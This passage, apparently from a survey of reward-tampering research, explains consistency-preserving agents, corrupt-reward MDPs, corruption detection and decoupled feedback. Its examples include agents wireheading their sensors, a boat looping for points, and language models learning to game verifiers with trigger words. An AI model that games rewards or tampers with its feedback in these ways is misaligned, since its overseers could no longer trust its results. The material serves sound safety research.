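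The reinforcement learning agent always went to a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The restricted agent first had to work out C, because the program gave it only B and two states that it could trust to be honest. In an honest state the two beliefs should agree, so each reward level r gives one equation:

B(r | s) = Σ C(u) · [u(s) = r].

The left side and the brackets are known, and the prior probabilities C(u) are unknown. In matrix form, the equations are b = Mc, and the least-squares solution is c = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀb. One state yields seven equations, too few for ten unknowns. Two states yield fourteen, and the agent recovered C exactly from two well-chosen states. The choice matters because a state on which the candidate utility functions agree doesn't help distinguish them. In the chess example, the honest losing state gives the probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 directly, while the neutral state gives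 no information about them.

The restricted agent then chose among its CP actions, which under most settings led only to honest states. States with inverted sensors were usually not CP because the prior was not symmetric, and the swap in the chess example fails for the same reason. In one run the agent first went to an honest state with an expected utility of 0.96 and saw a reward of 1. Only one candidate fitted that reward, and the agent moved on to the honest state to which this candidate assigns the highest value, 2. By then one state with an inverted sensor had also become CP, because the remaining candidate assigns it the value 0 and inverting 0 changes nothing.

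This checks the algebra more than it tests the method. Everitt and Hutter built B from a prior over the same ten functions and a correct description of what each sensor setting does, so a matching C had to exist. If an agent learned B from experience, a matching C might not exist.

### What the result assumes

The theorem depends only on the definition of a CP action. Everitt and Hutter make several further assumptions so that the agent still has useful actions available and learns the truth from the rewards it sees.

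B and C must agree in honest states, because otherwise honest actions could fail the test along with tampering. This requirement also replaces Armstrong's principle. If an agent could predict the teacher's verdict but had not adjusted C to match, asking for the verdict would not be CP, even though the verdict is true.

Everitt and Hutter suggest three ways to make B and C agree. Designers could recover C from B, as in the experiment, using situations where they are sure the agent has not tampered with anything, or an action such as doing nothing. They could instead start from C and construct B. This provably works, but it needs a description of how each state distorts the reward, and Everitt and Hutter doubt anyone could write one. Or they could give the agent two universal priors of Solomonoff's kind, one over environments and one over utility functions, and hope that the two are close enough.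 The first method looks the most practical to me because it requires the least from the designers, but Everitt and Hutter leave open what to do if no prior over the chosen candidate utility functions fits B.

Everitt and Hutter simply assume that some CP action exists. This follows from the agreement between B and C if the agent is certain that some action will leave its sensor uncorrupted, but a Bayesian agent is seldom certain. If every action has a one in a million chance of corrupting the sensor, then every action may lead to a state where B and C disagree, and the agent has no CP action.

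They ask whether the condition could hold only on average over states. The states X and Y from before suggest that this would not be enough. Suppose the sensor reports 1 in X and −1 in Y, whatever the teacher thinks. On average, B and C both give each reward probability 1/2, so the relaxed condition holds, and the value is correctly 0. But a 1 in X and a −1 in Y are both evidence for the first candidate, so the agent will become certain of it whether or not it is correct. The relaxed condition removes the immediate gain from tampering but does not protect the beliefs that later actions would rely on.

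The argument assumes that an agent deludes itself only on purpose, which justifies replacing the inner reward with the observed one. The theorem shows that the agent has no motive to tamper. Under the assumption, it therefore doesn't, so the observed reward equals the inner reward and the agent learns about u* as a Bayesian should. Everitt and Hutter call the assumption very natural. People who train agents by reward already take it for granted, and reprogramming a sensor normally takes effort that the agent could spend on something else. Everitt and Hutter concede that the agent might still delude itself inadvertently, or that somebody else might tamper with it.

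The agent is merely indifferent to tampering that passes the test. In the neutral state, an honest sensor and a sensor stuck at 0 have the same value, so a small advantage elsewhere, such as saving power by switching the sensor off, would decide between them. Everitt and Hutter also argue that altering a signal can never make it more informative, so they expect the agent to prefer an honest one. This argument works against a stuck sensor but not against a swap, which loses no information and leaves the agent wrong but as certain as before.

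The assumption also relies on B being right about the sensor. If the agent does not know that an action will jam the sensor, the action passes the test and the agent believes whatever the jammed sensor reports. Hibbard's proposal needs an accurate model too, and his page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* answers that agents with bad models have much simpler failures, such as drying one's hair with a pistol. That answer is fair for an agent that is wrong about everything, but an agent can also have a mostly accurate model and still be wrong about one detail of its sensor.

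The model's most serious limitation is that it has only one action and one reward, which Everitt and Hutter chose for simplicity. Nothing comes after the reward, so the agent never uses what it learns. An agent that maximises Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s) directly would behave the same way. Everitt and Hutter object that with many actions such an agent would either keep the same C and never learn, or replace C after each reward and so pursue a slightly different goal at every step. In the second case, it would have a reason under its present goal to prevent the next change, and in the extreme it would rewrite itself to remove its ability to learn. Their agent is meant to avoid this by evaluating actions with its later beliefs, but the 2016 paper does not prove that it does.

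Longer sequences also raise a problem that doesn't arise with a single action. Suppose the agent takes the CP action of sticking its sensor at 0 in the neutral state, and the sensor stays stuck. B then predicts 0 in every state, so losing is no longer CP, and neither is any other state to which C gives a real chance of a nonzero value. The agent may have confined itself to states that it expects to have value 0. In 2018 Everitt and Hutter returned to sequences of actions with a different test for corrupted data.

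### Utility functions that value delusion

The theorem removes the reward from the formula, but the sensor can still affect the result through u(s) if a candidate utility function assigns higher utility to states of delusion. Everitt and Hutter address this direct wireheading separately.

They call a utility function *inner-state-based* if it depends only on the inner state, š. For such a function,

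Σ B(s | a) · u(s) = Σ B(š | a) · u(š),

because the different sensor settings that go with one inner state all have the same utility, and their probabilities add up to B(š | a). An average of inner-state-based functions is also inner-state-based. If every candidate is of this kind, the restricted agent has no reason to tamper for evidence and none to tamper for its own sake. Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter that his model-based functions differ in spirit from these, but they think that a similar argument covers both.

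The designers still have to choose candidate utility functions that ignore the sensor, which means identifying the sensor in an unreadable state. The CP condition was supposed to spare them that task. Everitt and Hutter therefore consider functions that *almost* ignore the sensor. If changing d never changes u(s) by more than ε, then the value of an action is within ε of what it would be if the sensor were accurate. They suggest constructing such functions by writing the state as a string of bits, applying a function to each stretch of k bits, and adding up the results. A sensor that takes up only a few bits can then change the total only a little. This requires the string to be laid out roughly as the world is, and the teacher to care about all parts of the world about equally, as when each place with a happy human adds the same amount. A chess judge who cares only about one board does not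 meet the second requirement.

They also suggest, more hopefully, that functions favouring delusion may have too little prior probability ever to tip a decision, and that it may be safe to admit every computable utility function. The CP condition gives some support for this that they do not mention. If the sensor is stuck at 1, B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1. C must do the same, so every candidate with positive probability must value the state at 1. A single such candidate that gives the state a different value is enough to rule the action out. However, this protection depends on how exact the test is.

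### When B and C only roughly agree

No real agent will satisfy B(r | s) = C(r | s) exactly, so a program has to accept some tolerance. Everitt and Hutter list the effect of this tolerance among their open questions. For a single action, the answer follows from the shorter proof above. V(a) is the expected reward under B, and the expected utility of the state is the expected reward under C. Let τ be the share of probability that must move between rewards to turn B(r | s) into C(r | s). Each unit of probability moved changes the expected reward by at most the gap between the highest and lowest rewards, so tampering can raise V(a) above the expected utility by at most τ times this gap.

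In the chess example the gap is 2. When the agent loses with its sensor stuck at 1, τ is 2/3, so the bound is 4/3, and the value rises by exactly that amount, from −1/3 to 1. With a tolerance of τ = 0.01, the agent could gain at most 0.02. The theorem still limits the incentive to tamper when the agreement is slightly off, but the agent will act on the small incentive that remains when two honest options differ in value by less than the possible gain.

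The kind of tampering the tolerance allows is more worrying than how much the agent gains by it. Suppose the agent is 99.5 percent sure that winning is worth 1. If it wins and sets its sensor to always read 1, B and C differ by only 0.005, so the tolerance allows the action. The agent can then no longer be corrected on the question it was most confident about, and in the remaining 0.5 percent of cases it was wrong. Small shifts can also add up over many actions. If the tolerance allows an expected shift of 0.01 towards a convenient utility function at each step, sixty steps could raise the expected belief in it from 1/3 to above 0.9.

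## Corrupt-reward Markov decision processes and what cannot be learned in them

Everitt and Hutter proved in 2016 that their agent has no motive to falsify its reward. However, the agent can learn the true reward only if the teacher's verdicts are correct and the agent never falsifies its reward by accident. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues dropped both conditions and asked what an agent can learn about the true reward when some of the rewards it sees are false.

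### The model

A corrupt-reward Markov decision process, or CRMDP, is a Markov decision process with one extra part. Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, which is what the state deserves under the designers' intentions. A corruption function K turns it into the observed reward,

R̂(s) = Kₛ(R(s)),

and only R̂(s) reaches the agent. In an honest state, Kₛ leaves every reward unchanged. In a corrupt state, it can turn any reward into any other.

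The corruption function K plays nearly the same role as the delusion function d of the 2016 model, which also varied from state to state. But d only distorted a correct reward before it reached the agent, while K covers any departure from the reward the designers intended, including the teacher's own mistakes. The agent always knows which state it is in, but it may not know the transition function, the true rewards or K. K never changes, so a corrupt state gives the same false reward on every visit, and the error does not average out over many readings as random sensor noise would.

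The definition covers failures that look quite different. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), for example, an agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20 percent more on average than human players. The designers wanted the boat to win races, so the true reward might depend on its final position or its time. On the loop the true reward is 0, and K raises it to a high observed reward, even though no sensor failed and the game counted the points correctly.

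In another example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum. Kₛ turns every true reward into 1 when s is the shower and changes nothing in other states. Wireheading corresponds to a set of states in which the agent has taken over its reward channel, and K makes the observed reward in those states very different from the true one. The model does not record whether the agent meant to reach those states, so K represents a sensor the agent has rewired and one that water has shorted in the same way if they report the same number.

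Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets over t steps than an agent that knew the environment from the start. If the robot stands in the shower for 100 steps at a true reward of 0 when it could have earned 0.8 per step by cleaning, its regret is 80, regardless of what its sensor reported. The agent knows only that its environment belongs to some class of CRMDPs, and its worst-case regret is the highest regret it has in any member of that class.

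### The No Free Lunch theorem

Suppose nobody knows anything about the corruption, so the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, with reward levels spaced evenly from 0 to 1. Everitt and colleagues proved that in this class, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as the highest worst-case regret of any policy.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. In the mirror image, a state with true reward r has true reward 1 − r instead, and the corruption function first undoes this change:

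K⁻ₛ(x) = Kₛ(1 − x).

The observed reward in the mirror image is Kₛ(1 − (1 − r)) = Kₛ(r), as in the original. The agent sees the same things in both environments, so it behaves the same way. Each step that earns r in one earns 1 − r in the other, so a policy that earns G over t steps in the original earns t − G in the mirror image.

Write *best* and *worst* for the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn in the original. The highest total in the mirror image is then t − *worst*, and the policy's regret is

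- in the original: *best* − G
- in the mirror image: (t − *worst*) − (t − G) = G − *worst*.

These add up to *best* − *worst*, so at least one of them is at least half that gap. The gap is also the largest regret any policy could have in the original. Applying the argument to the environment where the gap is largest gives the theorem.

Two states are enough to show it. Suppose the robot can be in the shower or in the kitchen, where it bakes cakes, and can move freely between them. Rewards are 0 or 1. It observes 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen, and four environments fit these observations:

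| True reward: shower, kitchen | Corrupt states | Regret per step, always shower | Always kitchen | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | none | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | both | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | shower | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot cannot learn from its observations which row it is in. If it always stays in one place, its worst-case regret is 1 per step, the highest possible. Alternating reduces this to 1/2, the lowest the theorem allows.

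In their conclusion, Everitt and colleagues overstate the theorem by writing that no agent can outperform a random one. They did not prove this, and it is false for worst-case regret. If the robot has three actions, two of which lead to the shower and one to the kitchen, then choosing at random puts it in the shower two thirds of the time. Its worst-case regret is then 2/3 per step, compared with 1/2 if it alternates between the two rooms. The claim does hold for averages, because a policy's totals in an environment and in its mirror image always add up to t. An agent that considers the two equally likely therefore expects t/2 whatever it does.

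Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising, because observed reward has no connection to true reward when the class contains every corruption function. The theorem is useful because it shows that any positive result needs an assumption about K.

### Safe states and easy environments

The main assumption limits the corruption. The designers have made sure that some states are safe, such as those where the robot is back in the laboratory. At most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. The agent may know q, but it does not know which states are corrupt.

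In every example, the observed reward is high and the true reward is at or near 0, so the assumption that the two never differ by more than some small amount fails.

Everitt and colleagues add three conditions that make an environment easy:

- The agent can get from any state to any other, so it can never fall into a trap.
- In every state it has an action that lets it stay there.
- For every number δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ. At least half of them, for example, have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

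The last condition rules out environments where the only good state is a corrupt one with an observed reward of 0, which no agent could recognise as good. Everitt and colleagues concede that agents outside toy problems usually cannot stay wherever they like. They include the condition partly because a negative result is stronger if the agent fails even in an easy environment. They do not assume that the safe states have high rewards, since the agent could then stay in one of them and ignore the problem.

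### Two agents that fail in easy environments

Everitt and colleagues then tested two idealised agents against these assumptions. One maximises expected observed reward. The other, called the CR agent, assigns a probability to every CRMDP in the class, each of which includes a corruption function. It maximises expected *true* reward and treats observed reward only as evidence. If it concludes that a state with high observed reward is probably corrupt, it avoids that state.

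They proved that both agents can do almost as badly as possible. In one class of easy environments, with n risky states of which two may be corrupt, the worst-case regret of either agent approaches 1 − 1/n per step, which is 0.9 for n = 10.

Suppose an agent can move freely between ten risky states and observes a reward of 0.1 in state 1, 0.2 in state 2, and so on up to 1 in state 10. After exploring, a reward maximiser stays in state 10. But the true reward is 0.1 in state 10 and 1 in state 1, while the other eight observations are correct. Only two states are corrupt, and the ten true rewards are still 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so the environment is as easy as it would be without corruption. The agent gets a true reward of 0.1 per step for ever, although it could have got 1 per step in state 1, where it observed the lowest reward.

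The second corrupt state keeps the environment easy. If only state 10 were corrupt, two states would have a true reward of 0.1 and none would have 1, which would violate the condition on high rewards.

Which state the CR agent prefers depends on its prior. An agent that is suspicious of perfect scores might settle in state 9, but another environment produces the same observations when the true reward is 0.1 in state 9 and 1 in state 1. An agent so suspicious that it prefers state 1 fails when nothing is corrupt, because the true reward there is then the observed 0.1. Whichever state the agent prefers, some environment in the class makes it the worst choice, and the agent cannot detect this. The proof only needs a prior that ranks one state strictly above the others for some pattern of observations, which almost every prior does.

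Adding more states does not reduce the regret. With 1,000 risky states, the same construction gives a regret of 0.999 per step, even though the two corrupt states make up only 0.2 percent of the total.

Worst-case regret is arguably an unfair test of a Bayesian agent. If the CR agent gives the bad environment a probability of one in a million, it expects to lose almost nothing by ignoring it, and no other agent has a higher expected true reward under the same beliefs. The theorem matters only if the prior might be wrong about K. That is a serious possibility, since designers who knew where their rewards were likely to be false would normally correct them. The objection to worst-case regret is even weaker for the reward maximiser, which looks for the highest observed reward and is therefore drawn to any error that pushes a reward to the maximum, as the boat was drawn to the lagoon. An agent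 that chooses at random among states with high observed rewards would be less exposed, because the construction depends on knowing where the agent will settle.

### How this fits with the 2016 theorem

The CR agent has no more motive to seek out false rewards than the consistency-preserving agent of 2016, but it can still end up permanently in a corrupt state. The two results are compatible because the 2016 theorem is about what an agent pursues, while the 2017 theorem is about what it can learn.

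The ten-state example shows the difference. Suppose the 2016 agent keeps learning from its rewards in this example, although the theorem covers only a single action. If the agent does not know that state 10 inflates its reward, it treats the observed reward of 1 as the true reward and discards every candidate utility function that gives state 10 another value. Its beliefs B and C now agree about state 10, so going there is consistency-preserving. The agent settles in state 10 without any incentive to deceive itself, and its true reward is 0.1.

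Everitt and Hutter had excluded this case by assuming that an agent deludes itself only on purpose, and by relying on a B that is accurate about the sensor. Everitt and colleagues note that their results do not apply when the exact relation between observed and true reward is known, because one can then work out an uncorrupted reward function. In their words, using reward as evidence is "no magic bullet". The agent fails because it sees a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never gets evidence that a reward there is false. It could get such evidence if it received feedback about one state while in another. Without that feedback, it needs a stronger assumption about the rewards themselves.

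### Smooth rewards and spiky corruption

Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that true rewards change gradually from one state to the next while false rewards stick out. The designers supply a distance between states, and the true rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between them:

|R(x) − R(y)| ≤ dist(x, y).

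If two *observed* rewards differ by more than this, at least one of them must be false. To find out which, the agent counts each state's conflicts. Mancuso and colleagues assume that every corrupt state has more conflicts with the honest states alone than any honest state has with all states together. (They also allow a version that adds up the sizes of the conflicts.)

The agent then sorts the states by their number of conflicts and goes down the list. It marks each state as corrupt if that state conflicts with any unmarked state, and stops at the first state that does not. This finds exactly the corrupt states. By the assumption, they all come before the honest ones. Each corrupt state conflicts with some honest state, so the agent cannot stop before marking them all. It then stops at the next state, because only honest states remain and they never conflict with each other.

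In the ten-state example, suppose the states lie in a row, each at a distance of 0.1 from the next. In the environment where both agents failed, state 9 has a true reward of 0.9 and its neighbour, state 10, has 0.1. These rewards differ by 0.8, far more than the distance allows, so this environment is no longer in the class. The observed rewards contain no conflicts, and the agent can trust all of them.

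For each corrupt state, the agent can also calculate bounds on the true reward. If an honest state at a distance of 1 has reward 9, the true reward is between 8 and 10. The agent replaces the false reward with the highest such lower bound and learns as usual. Mancuso and colleagues proved that it then finds an optimal policy, provided some optimal policy avoids all corrupt states. Otherwise, the gap between the bounds limits its regret. They suggest using the gap to decide which states to ask a supervisor about when it is impractical to ask about them all.

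They tested the method on a grid of 25 squares. The goal, in one corner, has reward 10, and the rewards fall with distance to 6 along the two far edges. The two corners next to the goal's corner have a true reward of 6 but an observed reward of 11. With distance measured in steps, each of these two corners conflicts with eight uncorrupted squares, while no uncorrupted square conflicts with any others. An agent trained on the observed rewards with a standard algorithm went straight to a corrupt corner and earned an average true reward of 48. With the detection method it earned 64, as much as an agent trained on the true rewards, but it needed 57,000 episodes instead of 31,410. On a second grid, they put two more corrupt squares in the way of the best route, so their guarantee no longer applied. The agent again reached 64, with about twice as many episodes as training on the true rewards took.

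The method depends on the distance between states, which the designers have to choose and match to the scale of the rewards. This seems possible for the shower, because one room with a perfect score stands out among ordinary rooms. The lagoon is harder because the states on the loop are close together and all have similar inflated rewards, so they conflict only with states outside the loop. For a rewired sensor, the distance would have to place the kitchen with an altered sensor close to the same kitchen with a working one, which again raises the problem of recognising a sensor in the agent's representation of the world.

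Another approach assumes that observed and true reward are correlated under a reference policy, such as the one human players follow. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this model. Among people playing CoastRunners normally, high scores and good finishes may go together, even though an agent can score points in the lagoon without finishing the race. An earlier method in this line of work penalises the agent for straying from the states that the reference policy visits, which guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The protection is strongest when the agent stays close to the reference policy, so a weak correlation leaves it little room to improve on that policy.

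### Corruption with a limited budget

A separate literature assumes a limit on how much corruption can happen over time. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) began this work for tasks with several steps, extending earlier work on single-state choices. The agent plays many episodes, and in some of them an adversary chooses the rewards and transitions. The agent does not know which episodes are corrupted or how many there are. They could all come at the start, when standard algorithms do most of their exploring and would draw lasting false conclusions.

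With N episodes and a total corruption of m, their bound on regret grows roughly as (1 + m)√N + m². Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, improved this to √N + m, which matches a known lower bound, and their agent does not need to know m. It runs several algorithms side by side, each built for a different amount of corruption, and compares their performance. Suppose there are 10,000 episodes, each worth at most 1, and the total corruption is 200. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the newer bound is 300, while the older one is about 60,000, which is useless because regret cannot exceed 10,000.

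These guarantees do not contradict the negative results, because the total corruption in a CRMDP eventually exceeds any such budget. In the ten-state example, state 10 always shows a reward 0.9 too high. The usual measure sums each round's largest error in any state, so the total corruption after N rounds is 0.9N. A bound of √N + 0.9N then allows an average regret of about 0.9, the figure Everitt and colleagues derived.

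Some bounds in this literature look better because they use a different definition of regret. In *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs*, Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026) study agents that know the transition function, and they calculate regret from the observed losses (a loss is a negative reward) rather than the true ones. By that measure, a robot that stands in the shower forever has no regret. The total corruption appears only under a square root in one of their bounds. Wei and colleagues, like Everitt and colleagues, calculate regret from the uncorrupted rewards.

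Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, do allow the corruption to continue forever. At each step, an adversary has a fixed probability ε, below one half, of replacing the reward with any number. Their agent records the rewards for each state and action, discards the extreme values and averages the rest. As data accumulates, its error shrinks to a level proportional to √ε, and Maity and Mitra proved that no method can avoid a remaining error of this order when the true rewards are noisy. If the true rewards have no noise, the agent can eliminate this error by taking the median, because more than half of the recorded rewards for each state and action will eventually be correct and identical.

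Taking the median of repeated readings would not help the robot in the shower, because the shower short-circuits the sensor and all of its readings there are false and agree with each other. The median would help if an adversary instead falsified a fifth of the rewards at random, since about 80 of 100 readings in the shower would then be correct. The two cases differ in whether the agent's choice of state affects how often it receives a false reward.

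Language models show the same contrast. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning with a verifier, a program or another model that checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) distinguishes systematic verifier errors, which a model can learn to trigger, from random ones, which it cannot. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds by training small models on sums of decimal numbers and adding errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. Flipping rewards at random slowed training, but the models ended up about as good as those trained without errors. Systematically rejecting correct answers in a common format had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

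Systematically rewarding wrong answers did lasting damage. In one experiment, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to begin with it and stopped improving at a mediocre level. When it was "python", they learned to write something that looked like code, followed by an arbitrary number, and their true reward fell almost to zero. In CRMDP terms, K changed the reward from 0 to 1 for every wrong answer containing the word. Egashira and colleagues found that the verifier's error rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome, and that training could collapse even when false acceptances were very rare at first. Similarly, the agents in the 2017 theorem can end up with low true reward when only two states in a thousand are corrupt.

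## Learning the value of one state while in another

The house robot sees the shower's reward only while standing in the shower. Everitt and colleagues call a state like this self-observing. If the observed reward is too high, no other observation contradicts it.

People usually have evidence about a state's value besides what they experience in it. For example, someone can learn from a doctor or a novel that a drug is harmful, without taking it. Everitt and colleagues extended their model so that an agent can also learn the value of one state while in another.

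### Decoupled feedback

In the extended model, which uses decoupled feedback, an agent in state s receives a pair (s′, R̂ₛ(s′)). Here s′ is a randomly drawn state, possibly s itself, and R̂ₛ(s′) is the reward the agent observes for s′ from s, or a blank, written #, if it cannot observe s′ from s. The feedback is corrupt wherever R̂ₛ(s′) differs from the true reward R(s′). Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the agent observes only the reward of its current state.

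An observation graph has an arrow from state s to state s′ whenever the agent can observe the reward of s′ while in s. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state's only arrow loops back to itself. With decoupled feedback, several arrows can point to the same state, so the agent can compare its observations of that state's reward from different states.

The limit on corruption still applies, but a state now counts as corrupt if any reward the agent observes while in it is false. As before, some states are safe, and at most q of the others are corrupt.

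Two states are enough to show the benefit. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt, so q = 1. It observes a reward of 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2:

| | Seen from state 1 | Seen from state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled feedback | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary reward | 0, # | #, 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

With ordinary reward, the agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both states to be corrupt. The true rewards could still be (0, 1), (0, 0) if state 2 is corrupt, or (1, 1) if state 1 is corrupt. With decoupled feedback, the agent can rule out everything except (0, 1), because any other answer would make the observations from both states false.

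The two sets of observations happen to agree. If the agent instead saw (0, 1) from state 1 and (1, 0) from state 2, it would know that one of the two states was corrupt but not which, and it would need a third state to find out.

### The majority-vote theorem

Everitt and colleagues generalised this into a theorem. Suppose that the agent can get from any state to any other. It can then learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time if, for every state s′, at least one of these conditions holds:

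- it can observe the reward of s′ from a safe state
- it can observe the reward of s′ from more than 2q states.

The first condition is enough because observations from safe states are always true. The second gives the agent at least 2q + 1 observations of s′, each from a different state. At most q of them are false, so at least q + 1 are true, and these all agree. The agent can therefore find the right answer by majority vote, without knowing q.

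Suppose the agent in the previous section's ten-state example, where two states are corrupt, could also observe state 10 from four other states. It would then have five observations, and at least three would show the true reward of 0.1. With only four observations, there could be a tie between true and false rewards.

The agent also has to collect the observations. The proof has it act at random until it has seen every pair of a current state and an observed state, and bounds the expected time by

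4D · A²ᴰ · S³,

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and D is the expected travel time between the two states that are farthest apart, by the best route. The bound is very loose. In the ten-state example, where any state is one step from any other, it comes to 400,000 steps. A random walk there actually needs about 520, because at each step it draws one of 100 equally likely pairs. In a large environment the bound grows exponentially with the travel time, so the theorem shows that the agent can learn the true reward, not that it can do so quickly.

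A more sophisticated agent could manage with fewer observations. Suppose q = 1 and the agent observes state A from three states, with one observation differing from the other two. The state that produced the differing observation must be the only corrupt one, so the agent can trust what it observes from every other state, even about a state it can observe from only one place. Everitt and colleagues mention this extension but don't work it out.

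The CR agent, which maximises expected true reward, needs no change to its reasoning once its data let it learn the true reward. Its average regret per step then falls to zero over time. The proof compares it with an agent that explores until it knows the true rewards and then runs UCRL2, an existing algorithm for learning how an environment responds to actions. Exploration adds a fixed amount to that agent's regret, which afterwards grows roughly as √t. The CR agent has, by definition, the lowest possible expected regret under its prior. If it kept incurring a fixed amount of regret per step in even one environment, its expected regret would grow in proportion to t and eventually exceed the other agent's, which is a contradiction.

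### Which kinds of feedback qualify

Everitt and colleagues applied the theorem to four ways of teaching an agent. Ordinary reward fails because the agent can observe only one state from each state. The theorem's conditions then hold only if every state is safe or q is 0, and in either case there is no corruption.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent infers the true reward function from the actions of a person who knows it. If the person goes left when they could have gone right, the states on the left are probably at least as good. This tells the agent about states other than its own, but only those within a few steps. The agent may therefore be able to learn about a given state from no more than 2q states.

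Stories work better because an agent that learns values from news reports, novels and fairy tales can hear about almost any situation from almost any state. More than 2q states may well provide evidence about each situation. Some states could still be corrupt, and Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that finds a state where it receives only stories about its own greatness. The agent would hear different stories in other states, and those would outweigh the flattering ones.

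The last method is a version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which a person occasionally gives the agent a careful evaluation of some situation. The person can do this while the agent is in the laboratory, a safe state, so one evaluation of each situation is enough. The house robot could ask someone in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower. Everitt and colleagues conclude that stories and careful evaluations can solve the problem of sensory corruption under reasonably realistic assumptions, and that ordinary reward and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning probably cannot. They expect an agent that combines several sources to be safest, and note that people learn their values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents' judgments.

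These verdicts assume that a story or an evaluation gives an exact reward, which is especially optimistic for stories. They also assume that corruption stays in one place. A broken sensor in the shower affects one state, but a sensor that the agent has rewired corrupts the reward in every room the agent enters. If there are n rooms and the sensor is either intact or rewired, there are 2n states, and n of them are corrupt. The vote would need each state to be observed from more than 2n states, but only 2n exist. Safe states still help if the agent reaches the laboratory with its sensor intact.

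### Can a cooperative learner wirehead?

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the method as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. At each step, both see the current state and act, and each sees the other's action.

In one example, a paper clip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.9, the human makes two paper clips, and the robot infers that paper clips are worth more and makes 90 of them, worth 81. If the robot mistook the paper clips for staples, it would make 90 staples, worth 9. The game rules out this mistake by assuming that the robot sees the human's action correctly.

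AI safety researchers disagreed, mostly in conversation at conferences, about whether such a robot could wirehead. Some thought it was immune. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) uses the same framework to argue that a robot can have a reason to accept being shut down. It describes the robot as maximising a reward that is uncertain and unobserved, so the robot has no reward signal to inflate. The robot uses its observations only as evidence, and falsifying them would only make it worse informed. Everitt and Hutter had made a similar point in 2016 about altered signals.

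Others replied that the robot observes only the human's action, not the reward function itself. The action depends on the reward function, but it reaches the robot through its sensors, just as a reward would. On this view, the robot is as vulnerable as any reinforcement learner.

Everitt and colleagues answered with a counterexample, retold here with a household robot. The robot can go to the kitchen, go to the bathroom, or wait and let the human steer it. When it waits in the bathroom, the human can push it towards the kitchen or hold it back. It is more likely to reach the kitchen if pushed than if held back, but it does not know either probability. Whatever the human does in the bathroom, the robot sees the human holding it back, and it ends up in the kitchen half the time. When it waits in the kitchen, the human cannot affect whether it moves to the bathroom.

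The robot considers two explanations:

| | Human prefers | What the human does in the bathroom | How well it works | Bathroom corrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | Kitchen | Pushes the robot out | Half the time | Yes |
| Hypothesis 2 | Bathroom | Holds the robot back | Half the time | No |

Both hypotheses predict exactly what the robot sees, so if it starts out thinking the bathroom is nine times as likely to be uncorrupted as corrupt, it will still think so after a million trials. It concludes that the human prefers the bathroom and stays there. If hypothesis 1 is true, the robot's regret is as high as it can be.

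The example works because the robot gets all its evidence about the two rooms in one of them. If the human could also steer the robot from the kitchen into the bathroom and never did, the robot would have evidence from the kitchen that contradicted what it saw in the bathroom. With two observations and q = 1, it still could not tell which room was corrupt, but it would know that one of them was and could look for evidence elsewhere. Requiring evidence from two places before the robot trusts a reward would not be enough in general, because several corrupt rooms could all give the same false evidence.

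Both sides of the dispute were partly right. Like the CR agent, the robot in the example does not aim to deceive itself but still ends up permanently in a corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues concede that they needed a much more elaborate construction than for ordinary reward. The human's influence has to be uncertain by just the right amount, and the honest room has to be uninformative. Cooperative learners may therefore be less vulnerable in practice.

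### Errors that are the same everywhere

The theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on what it is learning about. Everitt and colleagues consider this natural for faulty sensors. For example, water in the shower distorts everything the robot perceives there, but nothing it perceives in the kitchen.

A human teacher can make the same mistake in every state. Suppose the teacher wrongly believes that a cleaning product is harmless. The teacher will say so in the kitchen, in the laboratory and in every story they tell, so all the reports will agree and the vote will give the wrong answer. Under the theorem, a state is corrupt if even one observation from it is false, so every state from which the agent can ask about the product is corrupt, including the laboratory, which was assumed to be safe. Everitt and colleagues say that irrational actions and mistaken evaluations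 probably need different assumptions. Without any limit on corruption, the No Free Lunch theorem applies to decoupled feedback too.

### Decoupled approval

The 2017 theorem is about idealised agents that can visit every state and keep a table of what they saw. In 2020, a group at DeepMind that included Everitt and Krakovna adapted decoupling to neural networks.

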